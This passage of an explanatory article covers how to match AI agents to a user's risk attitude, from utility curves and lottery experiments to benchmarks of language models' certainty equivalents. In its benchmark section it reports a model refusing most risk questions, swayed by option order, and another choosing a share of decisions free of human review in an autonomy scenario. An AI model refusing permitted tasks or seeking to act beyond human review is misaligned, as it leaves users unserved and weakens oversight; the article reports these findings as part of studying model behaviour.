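# Matching AI systems to a user's risk preferences: imitation learning, prompting and preference modelling

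## What a risk attitude is and what it means to match one

A risk attitude is how far a person will give up average payoff to avoid, or to gain, a spread of possible outcomes. Economists have measured it in people for decades, mostly by offering them gambles. It has become a design question for AI because language models now work as agents that book, buy, invest and advise for somebody else, and such tasks often force a choice between a safe option and a riskier one that might turn out better. Calibrating an agent to its user, in the sense used here, means fitting its choices to that user's risk attitude. (Machine learning researchers also use the word for making a model's stated probabilities accurate, which is a different job.)

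*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of two people, Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Restaurant A is new and fashionable but takes no reservations, while restaurant B is mediocre but takes them. Both value dinner at A more than twice as much as dinner at B, and they agree that the chance of getting a table at A is about 50%. Nate chooses to try for a table at A, while Kate books B. An assistant that knew only the odds and how they rate the restaurants would have to make the same plan for both, which would be the wrong plan for one of them.

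### Putting a figure on caution

The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payoff: multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. A coin flip for $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. Expected utility theory does the same sum with the value of each payoff to the person in place of the payoff itself. The theory has three components, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022): a utility function *u* that gives every outcome a number, a probability for every event, and a rule that ranks options by their *expected utility*,

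EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Bets with the same average payoff can carry very different risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues list three bets, with payoffs in units of utility. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a draw from a million balls, one of which wins 5.5 million while all the others lose 1. Each bet averages about 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them as interchangeable.

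A *risk-neutral* person cares only about a gamble's average payoff. A *risk-averse* person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and a *risk-prone* person prefers the gamble. The *certainty equivalent* measures this attitude. It is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good as the gamble. If Kate would swap the $100 coin flip for any sure amount above $38 but not for any amount below it, her certainty equivalent is $38. She would give up $12 of the flip's $50 average payoff to avoid the risk, and economists call that $12 her risk premium.

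In expected utility theory the shape of *u* produces this behaviour. If the curve flattens as payoffs grow, the second $50 adds less than the first, and a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth less than a sure $50. Two families of curve are especially convenient because a single number fixes each of them. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, who fitted many such curves to the choices of language models, write them like this:

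- Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA): u(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α, for α above zero.
- Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA): u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

Take CARA with α = 0.01 per dollar and the same coin flip. The curve gives $100 a utility of 63.2 and gives nothing a utility of 0, so the flip has an expected utility of 31.6. The certainty equivalent is the sure sum with that same utility:

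CE = −ln(½ + ½e^(−1)) / 0.01 ≈ $38.

This person takes a sure $40 because its utility is 33.0, but flips the coin when the sure amount is $35, which has a utility of only 29.5.

The coefficient can't be interpreted without its unit. Wang and colleagues divide all payoffs by 250 before applying CARA, because otherwise the exponential term becomes too small for the computer to handle. Their setting of α = 2 is therefore equivalent to 0.008 per dollar, which values the $100 flip at about $40. A developer who used α = 2 without dividing the payoffs by 250 would build an agent that accepted 35 cents in place of the flip.

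The two families also differ in how they handle larger stakes. Under CRRA, if all the amounts double, so does the certainty equivalent. With γ = 0.5 and no other wealth counted, the $100 flip is worth $25 and a $1,000 flip is worth $250. The CARA person who wanted $38 for the $100 flip would sell the $1,000 flip for about $69, which is implausibly low. A coefficient that fits someone's small bets may be badly wrong for decisions about their savings. CRRA runs into difficulty when a gamble can pay nothing. Once γ reaches 1, a payoff of zero has a utility of minus infinity, and no chance of winning can make up for it. The usual remedy is to count the person's existing wealth. With γ = 1 and $1,000 already in hand, the $100 flip is worth about $49. The certainty equivalent then depends on a guess about wealth as well as on γ.

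### Noisy choices

Nobody switches cleanly at $38. People misread, hesitate and change their minds, so models of choice add noise. The commonest version is the *logistic choice rule*, in which the probability of taking a risky option R over a safe option S depends on the gap between their expected utilities:

P(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[EU(R) − EU(S)])).

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow the gap in utility. When β is very large, the person always picks the option with the higher utility. When β is close to zero, the person picks almost at random. In the example above, with β = 1, the person chooses the coin flip 89% of the time when the alternative is a sure $35, and 20% of the time when it is a sure $40. With β = 0.1, those figures are 55% and 47%, although the risk attitude is the same. An assistant should presumably copy the user's α but not the randomness in their choices, since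 few people would want an agent to reproduce their mistakes.

Language models choose words by the same formula. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that a model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) takes the place of utility, and that the temperature setting corresponds to 1/β. The model always picks the top-scoring token at temperatures near zero, and every token in its vocabulary becomes equally likely at very high temperatures.

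The logistic rule can distort estimates of risk aversion based on people's choices. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) compare a sure $5 with a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.9 and $60 with probability 0.1. Under CRRA, anyone with a coefficient above 0.19 prefers the $5, and more risk-averse people should choose the gamble less often. The rule predicts this only up to a coefficient of 0.75. Above that, the predicted chance of choosing the gamble rises again, because high coefficients shrink the difference in utility between the options and the rule treats a tiny difference as near-random choice. One observed frequency can then fit two different coefficients, and very risk-averse people appear less risk-averse than they are. Apesteguia and Ballester also reanalysed an experiment with 253 subjects. They estimated an average coefficient of 0.66 with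 noise on the utilities and 0.75 with noise on the coefficient itself, which avoids the problem. For the most risk-averse subjects, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

### Values, odds and risk

The theory still doesn't explain Kate's choice. If dinner at B has a utility of 1, dinner at A 2.2 and no dinner 0, then restaurant A has an expected utility of 1.1. This is higher than B's, so under the theory she would choose A.

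One solution is to change her numbers. Perhaps the stress of not knowing spoils the evening, making the gamble on A worth less to her than it seemed. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep her numbers as they are and model her attitude to risk separately. One formula they describe, the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, reduces the probability of getting the better outcome, for instance by squaring it. Kate's 50% chance at A then counts as 25%, which makes A worth 0.55, less than B.

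They give two main arguments for the separation. The first involves a third diner, Tate, who dislikes the food at A and is not averse to risk. Tate behaves as Kate does, but for a different reason. An assistant that watched them both book B could not tell them apart until A began to take reservations and Kate wanted to go there.

The second argument comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If we set the utility of nothing to zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility curve can fit both.

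Many economists treat utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, so they can reply to the argument from Tate that there is no fact about how much Kate "really" likes A for the summary to distort. The Allais choices are harder to answer, at least for anyone who wants to describe what people do. Even so, much of the work on language models uses a single utility curve, which is easier to fit.

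An assistant needs three pieces of information: what the user values, how likely the outcomes are, and how much risk the user accepts. A mistake in any of them can look like a wrong risk attitude. Suppose the user with α = 0.01 would rather have a sure $40 than the $100 coin flip, but the assistant flips the coin anyway. It may have the wrong coefficient, since the flip is worth $44 at α = 0.005. It may have the right coefficient but put the chance of winning at 60%, which makes the flip worth $48. Or it may be wrong about what the user values. If it assumes that the user needs $100 for a ticket home tonight and has no use for $40, flipping the coin makes sense at any level of caution.

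In all of these cases the user sees a reckless assistant, but the cases need different repairs. Suppose the assistant has the odds wrong and the developer blames its risk attitude. Raising the coefficient to about 0.0186 would stop the assistant from taking this flip, but it would also make the assistant accept as little as $30 in place of a coin flip whose odds it had right, $8 less than the user would want.

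Researchers who test the models themselves face the same ambiguity. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, point out that someone who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a large one may be risk averse or may have no use for a large sum. They did not try to separate the two in the models they tested. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated beliefs from decisions by asking each model how dangerous a situation looked before it acted. In a drone-navigation task, one model, Qwen3-Max, gave very different danger ratings to identical conditions, but whenever its ratings were similar it chose the same level of caution. Anyone who saw only its decisions could have attributed the inconsistency to its risk attitude, when it came from its assessment of the danger.

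A user can have more than one attitude to risk, so a developer has to decide which to match. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who dislikes risk both in each short-term investment and in the sum available at retirement. Safe choices every year may leave that sum too small, so an adviser who defers to one attitude can go against the other.

### Three methods and three kinds of data

A user cannot state a preference in advance for every choice an agent will face. Buchanan and Foster argue that the model's default risk attitude fills any gap the instructions leave. To replace that default with the user's attitude, a developer must rely on indirect evidence about the user. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) lists the evidence a shopping agent can use: prompts, conversation history, past behaviour and any available demographic details.

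Clatterbuck and colleagues pair three methods of fitting a model to a user with three kinds of evidence.

| Method | What the developer feeds in | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Records of behaviour | The user's actual choices |
| Prompting | Instructions in ordinary language | The user's self-report |
| Preference modelling | Ratings or comparisons of options | The user's choices between lotteries |

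In imitation learning, an investment agent might learn from the user's trading app history. It could copy the trades directly, or infer the aims and risk tolerance that would explain them and apply those to new cases. Prompting can be as simple as asking for a restaurant reservation and adding "be risk averse".

In preference modelling, a travel agent might ask the user to choose between two itineraries. One takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours with probability 0.6. The other takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours with probability 0.6. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either, and the user's choice shows how they feel about the spread. From many such choices, the agent learns a scoring function for trips the user has never seen. A developer's choice of method largely determines which kind of evidence the system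 uses, and some kinds are more trustworthy than others.

The three methods overlap, as Clatterbuck and colleagues admit. A rating is itself behaviour, and they expect advanced agents to learn from a mixture of all three. One set of choices can even serve every method. Wang and colleagues simulated a user with a utility function that chose between two lotteries at a time. They put up to 40 of those choices into a model's prompt as examples. They also used choices generated in the same way for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the chosen answer, and for direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one.

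## What users' behaviour, self-reports and lottery choices reveal

Records of behaviour, self-reports and lottery choices can each be unreliable or invalid as measures of a user's risk attitude. A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when the developer repeats it, and *valid* if the result depends on the user's risk attitude and not on something else. Shoe size, for example, can be measured reliably, but an investment agent couldn't use it to infer a user's risk attitude.

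### Records and recollections

Suppose a developer wants a travel assistant to leave the right amount of time before a flight. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking how early the user usually gets to the airport, how often they miss flights, and how early they arrived for each of their last ten departures. Hardly anyone could answer the last question accurately. People remember surprising and unpleasant events best, so one missed flight may affect their answers more than nine uneventful ones. They also like to look sensible, though perhaps less so to a machine. A diary would avoid the memory problem, but someone recording their arrival times may start leaving home earlier.

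Electronic records avoid most of these problems. Clatterbuck and colleagues rate a user's trading history as highly valid data because it contains the same kind of decision that an investment agent will have to make. But a choice is evidence about risk only in comparison with the options the person turned down. Suppose a user bought an index fund on Tuesday. The developer can look up the price of every other fund that day, but the user may have considered only two of them. A model that treats all the others as rejected will learn preferences the user never had. The history also covers only situations the user has faced, so it contains no evidence about large sums for someone who has never had much to invest.

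### The Holt and Laury price list

Lottery tests solve the problem of missing alternatives because the experimenter writes both options. The best-known format is the *multiple price list*, a series of paired gambles in which the riskier one becomes steadily more attractive. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people, mostly students, a list of ten pairs. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both options and rises by ten percentage points with each pair.

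| Row | Chance of higher payoff | Average of A | Average of B | CRRA coefficient of someone who picks A for the last time here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | below −0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 to −0.49 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
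| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 to 1.37 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | above 1.37 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | (B is better for certain) |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and then switches to B, because B has the higher average payoff from row five onwards. About two thirds of the subjects chose A more than four times, even though no prize exceeded $4.

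The list is harder to complete than it looks. A person with a settled preference should not return to A after choosing B, yet 28 of the 212 subjects did so the first time they filled it in. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that ordinary users would make mistakes or give up. A developer can instead show one random pair of gambles at a time, which is easier to follow, but must then estimate the user's risk attitude statistically from the answers.

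### Imaginary money and cash

Holt and Laury next multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. In the largest version, option B paid $346.50 or $9. Many subjects completed the enlarged list twice, first for imaginary money and then for cash. They then repeated the original list. The table gives the average number of safe choices out of ten.

| Size of enlarged payoffs | People | Original list, cash | Enlarged, imaginary | Enlarged, cash | Original list again, cash |
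|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

People became much more cautious as the stakes rose when they played for cash, but raising the stakes made almost no difference when the money was hypothetical. Of the 93 people who faced both versions at 20 times the original payoffs, 44 made more safe choices for cash and only 7 made fewer. At 90 times, six of the 18 people refused the riskier option B until row ten, where it was certain to pay more.

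This is a problem for a calibration quiz in an app, which would almost certainly use imaginary money. Five safe choices fit a CRRA coefficient of about 0.3, and seven fit about 0.8. An agent with the lower coefficient would value a coin flip between $346.50 and $9 at about $143, and one with the higher coefficient at about $77. A developer who relied on choices made with imaginary money would build an agent that took risks its user would refuse.

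The order of the tasks probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone saw the original list first, and the economist Glenn Harrison and colleagues found that this makes people react more strongly to the larger payoffs. Holt and Laury accepted in a 2005 follow-up that their design had mixed the effects of task order and payoff size. But simple drift over the session cannot fully explain the result, because the same people went back to about five safe choices when the small payoffs returned.

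The results also don't fit either of the standard one-number utility curves. Under CRRA, multiplying all the payoffs by 20 should leave the number of safe choices unchanged. Under CARA, a coefficient of 0.2 per dollar correctly predicts about five safe choices on the original list, but it predicts nine at 20 times the payoffs, where people averaged about six. Holt and Laury therefore combined the two:

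u(x) = (1 − e^(−a·x^(1−r))) / a.

The expo-power utility function becomes CARA when r is zero and approaches CRRA as a shrinks to zero. The best estimates were r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, which imply a relative risk aversion of about 0.3 at $2 and 1.2 at $180. A developer who wants one curve to cover both a user's small purchases and their savings may need two parameters.

### One question for 22,000 Germans

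*Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) reports a representative German survey in which 22,019 adults rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% chose 0.

To compare such answers with real choices, the economists sent interviewers to the homes of 450 other people. The interviewers asked the same question, then offered a choice between a 50% chance of €300 and each of a series of sure amounts from €0 to €190, with a one-in-seven chance of payment. People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks needed a larger sure amount to give up the lottery, about €6 more for each extra point on the scale. The relationship is clear but weak. By the published estimates, the answers account for only about 5% of the differences in the sure amount at which people switched.

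The survey also asked about willingness to take risks in driving, finance, sport and leisure, health, and career. Most correlations between pairs of the six answers were close to 0.5. Dohmen and colleagues found that a single weighted sum of the answers, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, explained about 60% of it. So people do seem to have a general level of boldness, but many are bolder in one part of life than in another. The true figure may be lower than 60%, because all six questions used the same scale, and a habit of ticking high numbers would raise every correlation.

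The general question predicted four kinds of risky behaviour, but a question about the relevant part of life predicted each one better. The table shows how many percentage points more common each behaviour was among people who scored one standard deviation higher, with age, gender, height, parents' education, income and wealth held constant.

| Behaviour | Share of people | General question | Matching question |
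|---|---|---|---|
| Household owns stocks | 34% | +2.9 | +11.7 (finance) |
| Plays sport | 66% | +6.1 | +14.3 (sport and leisure) |
| Self-employed | 8% | +2.4 | +3.6 (career) |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 | +6.0 (health) |

The financial question, by contrast, had no significant relationship with smoking. The developer of an investment agent would therefore learn much more from asking about financial risk than about risk in general. However, all these behaviours are self-reported, and some respondents may have called themselves risk-takers in health matters because they smoked, in which case their answers describe their behaviour rather than predict it.

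### Methods that disagree about who is cautious

Different methods of measuring risk preference give different numbers and also rank people differently, so a developer can't convert one method's results into another's the way one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Even a small change to a lottery task can reverse the result. Holt and Laury describe earlier experiments in which people asked a high price to sell a gamble they owned, as if they enjoyed risk, but offered a low price to buy one, as if they disliked it. (Clatterbuck and colleagues report this the wrong way round.)

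In the most thorough comparison, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures over a full day. These included self-ratings, reports of how often people did risky things such as drinking or gambling, and laboratory tasks, most of them for real money. The average correlation between a self-rating and a laboratory task was 0.06. If scores follow a bell curve, two measures with that correlation rank two people's caution in the same order about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

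The laboratory tasks hardly correlated with one another either, averaging 0.08, against 0.20 for the self-ratings. Frey and colleagues also ranked participants on every measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the laboratory tasks, these averages were almost what random ranking would produce.

The study did find a general risk factor, which accounted for 61% of the variation that its statistical model explained. The model explained only 31% of the total variation, so the general factor accounts for about 19% of the total, and the 61% is not equivalent to the 60% in the German survey. The factor accounts for almost none of the variation in the laboratory tasks.

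Random error does not fully explain the gap, which remained when Frey and colleagues corrected the correlations for that error. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures from 579,114 people and found correlations of about 0.1 or less between the three types of measure. Differences in the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed.

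Some of the tasks probably measure other abilities as well as risk preference. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better working memory and number skills rated themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. In behavioural tasks, the link averaged about zero but varied widely between tasks. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, report that older adults look more risk-seeking than younger ones in tasks where they have to learn that a tempting option is a bad one. An agent that imitated older adults' choices in such a task would reproduce their slow learning.

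### When words and actions conflict

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a user's *stated preferences*, which the user reports, from *revealed preferences*, which best explain the user's behaviour. Economists usually class lottery choices for real money as revealed preferences. Choices between imaginary lotteries are closer to stated preferences, since the user only says what they would do.

A user might rate their willingness to take financial risk at 2 out of 10 but have an account full of speculative options. An agent that copies the trades will buy more options, while one that follows the rating will buy bonds. Both measurements may be accurate, so collecting more data may not settle which to follow. The user may want an agent because they regret their own trades, or they may have misjudged themselves and find the bonds intolerable within a month.

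Which preferences an agent should match depends partly on its job. An agent that stands in for the user has more reason to act as the user would, while a tool for reaching the user's goals has more reason to follow their considered view. Clatterbuck and colleagues also mention *deep preferences*, the ones that would best serve a person's fundamental values, but set them aside because they are the hardest to elicit. They suggest following up observed choices with questions, such as how satisfied the user was with a particular trade. This at least makes the user aware of the conflict, which only they can resolve.

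### Are lotteries the worst evidence?

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer actual behaviour and general self-ratings, and advise against relying on hypothetical lottery choices. Evidence on the stability of these measures supports their advice. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for reports of risky activities and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Mata and colleagues found that after five years the retest correlation was about 0.5 for self-ratings and 0.2 for lottery choices. Frey and colleagues found that combining several lottery tasks into one score improved stability little, so using more lotteries may not help much.

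A stable answer can still be wrong, since someone may hold the same flattering view of themselves for ten years. Mata and colleagues point out that people may also change their standard of comparison, so that a 70-year-old who answers 6 means "adventurous for my age". It is more important that a measure predicts what people later do, but there is little evidence on this. Mata and colleagues found only a few suitable studies. The results favoured self-reports, though some of the studies measured related traits rather than risk attitude itself. Seven years later, Bagaïni and colleagues still called for more studies of this kind.

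The case for observed behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the reliability of 0.60 comes from people's own reports of what they do rather than from logs of the kind an AI agent would read. Reliability also ranges from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Bagaïni and colleagues note that such reports partly reflect opportunity and addiction. Someone without a car cannot drive recklessly, and a smoker may want to stop. A developer also cannot treat behaviour and self-ratings as substitutes, since these two recommended sources barely correlate.

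A self-rating also has no units. An agent that must choose between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 needs a parameter such as α or γ, which a rating of "6 out of 10" doesn't provide. Dohmen and colleagues convert ratings to CRRA coefficients. For a person with no wealth, a rating of 0 corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.9, and each further point lowers it by 0.381, so a rating of 5 gives about 1.0. But they based the conversion on answers to a hypothetical investment question, which is the kind of evidence that Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust.

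That investment question asked people how much of a €100,000 prize they would put into an asset equally likely to double or halve in value. The answers strongly predicted who owned stocks but did not predict smoking or self-employment. The advice against lotteries is therefore sound for an agent that plans holidays or gives health advice, but too broad for one that invests. As a reasonable compromise, an investment agent could use a question about financial risk to rank the user and a few simple gambles to set the scale.

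### Starting from the average

When a developer knows nothing about a user, the population average is the obvious starting point. It remains useful after the user has answered a question, because part of any unusual answer is noise. The standard correction is

best estimate = average + reliability × (answer − average).

The average answer in the German survey was 4.4. With a reliability of 0.61, an agent's initial estimate for a user who answers 8 should move 61% of the way from the average to that answer, to about 6.6. An agent that used the 8 unadjusted would carry the measurement error into its decisions. For a laboratory task with a reliability of 0.25, the estimate should move only a quarter of the way from the average to the user's score.

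Some developers may want to refine the average with demographic data. Dohmen and colleagues found that women rated themselves about 0.6 points lower than men of the same age and height, and that being 20 years older was associated with a rating about 0.7 points lower. Taller people and people with highly educated parents rated themselves as more willing to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same research as showing the opposite for these two groups, so a developer who relied on their claim would adjust the defaults for both in the wrong direction.

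Demographic traits add little to predictions of risk preference, even when the direction of each effect is right. Gender, age and height together explained about 12% of the variation in ratings. The unadjusted gap between the average man and the average woman was 0.9 points on a scale where people typically differ by more than 2. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen man about 39% of the time. The gap also depends on how risk preference is measured. Holt and Laury found that men were slightly less cautious on the original list of lottery choices, but the difference disappeared when the cash payoffs were large. Mata and colleagues describe a study of 951 Germans in which differences by sex and age appeared in self-ratings but not in lottery tasks.

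Demographic defaults also face a moral objection. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an agent using them fails to treat people as individuals, and that its mistakes harm some groups more than others. If an investment agent assumes that women are cautious, bold women will earn lower returns than equally bold men until somebody corrects the setting. Accepting this disparity might be worth considering if the developer had no other way to learn a user's risk preferences, but the user can state them in a few seconds, and demographic data would predict the answer poorly.

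The default for users who skip the question could be slightly more cautious than the average, because Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that taking too much risk on someone's behalf may be a worse mistake than taking too little. Bold users would lose some return until they answered, but the agent would not need data on anyone's sex, age or height.

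## How a model's own risk attitude is measured

A developer who knows how much risk the user accepts must also measure how much the model takes, both before and after changing the model or its prompt. The first measurement shows whether the model needs to become more or less cautious. An instruction to be careful helps if the user is more cautious than the model, but makes the mismatch worse if the model is already more cautious than the user. The second measurement shows how closely the changed model matches the user. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and ran the same tests on it before and after training.

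### Varying the sure amount

One procedure finds the model's certainty equivalent. In the basic version that Mikaelson and colleagues used, the prompt offers a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, or else a sure number of tokens, which have no value outside the game. The researchers set the sure amount at 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 15, and gave the model each version 50 times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. They then fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount x:

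P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c₀ + c₁x))).

The certainty equivalent is −c₀/c₁, the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model takes the sure amount in 10% of runs at 7 tokens, 50% at 8 and 90% at 9, its certainty equivalent is 8 tokens and its risk premium is 2.

A model that always picks the option with the higher average payoff will usually score 9.5 rather than 10. It chooses the coin flip when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, equal to the coin flip's average, so the curve crosses 50% between 9 and 10. A score of 9.5 therefore counts as risk neutral.

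Some of the gambles paid in dollars, others in years of life or computing speed. To compare them, Mikaelson and colleagues expressed each certainty equivalent as a position between the worst payoff L and the best payoff H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L).

A risk-neutral model would score 0.5, and the model with a certainty equivalent of 8 scores 0.4. The researchers did not convert the results into CARA or CRRA coefficients because they saw no good evidence that a single stable utility curve explains a model's choices. A developer therefore can't use the score to work out what the model would pay for a different gamble.

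### Newer models follow the average

Mikaelson and colleagues gave this test to fifteen OpenAI models. Among the full-size versions, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. The answers also became steadier. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked them to reason first or showed all eleven sure amounts together. Both changes make it easier to compare averages.

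Older models could already calculate expected values, so better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain why newer models are risk-neutral. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Eleven of the fourteen models wrote out an expected value in at least 93% of these cases, and arithmetic mistakes were rare. The older models more often chose according to the story in the prompt instead of the expected value. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but if it does, the newer models are risk-neutral because they apply the expected-value rule whatever the story.

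Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, is an exception. Its certainty equivalent varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, against less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Swapping the order of the options moved it by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Neither change moved the other three models at all. (Mikaelson and colleagues at one point describe Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but these figures are spreads, so larger ones mean less stability.)

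Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused too many of the questions to be profiled, including 69% of those about tokens for a human. The paper treats this as extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer is not the same as choosing the safe option. On a question about AI autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first in the prompt and 1% when the sure option came first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 refused nothing and was close to neutral in the token game, so these exceptions don't extend to every Claude model.

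### Whose money, how much and what for

A model can give different answers about the same coin flip when it chooses for somebody else. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human whose preferences the models had to estimate. In a further version, each token was worth $10 to the human. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human | For a human, $10 a token |
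|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

When no money was involved, five of the nine models were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. A developer who asked Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 to choose for itself would miss nearly all of the caution it shows when choosing for a user.

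Opus 5 would accept about $79 in place of a coin flip for $200, and GPT-5.6 about $95. A user with a CARA coefficient of 0.01 per dollar would accept $57. Both models take too much risk for that user, but GPT-5.6 needs a much larger correction. Even people of ordinary caution may be more careful than these models, since someone with a CRRA coefficient of 0.3, typical of Holt and Laury's subjects when the stakes were small, would accept 7.4 tokens, equivalent to $74 for the $200 coin flip.

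Larger stakes made some models more risk-averse. In one test, a coin flip paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose in steps from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the risk, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average at the lowest stakes and 15% at the highest. The share rose from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5 and from zero to 8% for GPT-5.6. A test at small stakes can therefore mislead a developer about how a model will behave at large ones, as it can with people.

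Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout that test. But in another test, which used coin flips between nothing and double the expected value, it gave up 15% of the expected value to avoid the risk at $4 and 38% at $200. The prompt for the first test included the gamble's expected value, which may have steered the model towards it.

A model's measured risk attitude also depends on what the decision is about. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote thirteen scenarios, including one in which the manager of a teachers' pension fund must choose between a certain annual return and a fund with equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year for ten years. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in the other scenarios, but here they gave up more than a fifth of the 7% average return for certainty. Their answers mentioned the hardship that a poor decade would cause retired teachers.

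Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, most of all in those about its own autonomy and influence. In one version, it chose the right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over a coin flip between 80 and 10. It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, so its choice may reflect a lack of interest in the prize rather than an attitude to risk.

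### Reading the scores for A and B

The other procedure uses the scores from which a model computes its answer. Buchanan and Foster applied it to choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the returns spread. They assumed that a portfolio's value to the model is

V = μ − bR, where R = μ² + σ².

The coefficient b is positive for a risk-averse model and zero for a neutral one. The procedure has four steps:

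1. Describe two portfolios, for example A with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B with 12% and 20%. End the prompt with "I choose Option".
2. Read the model's scores for the tokens A and B, and subtract one from the other.
3. Swap the portfolios' labels and repeat. A bonus for the first position has the same sign both times, but a preference between the portfolios changes sign. Half the difference between the two gaps therefore contains only the preference.
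4. Do this for several hundred pairs, then use a regression to find the κ and b that best fit the equation: gap = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − b(R_A − R_B)].

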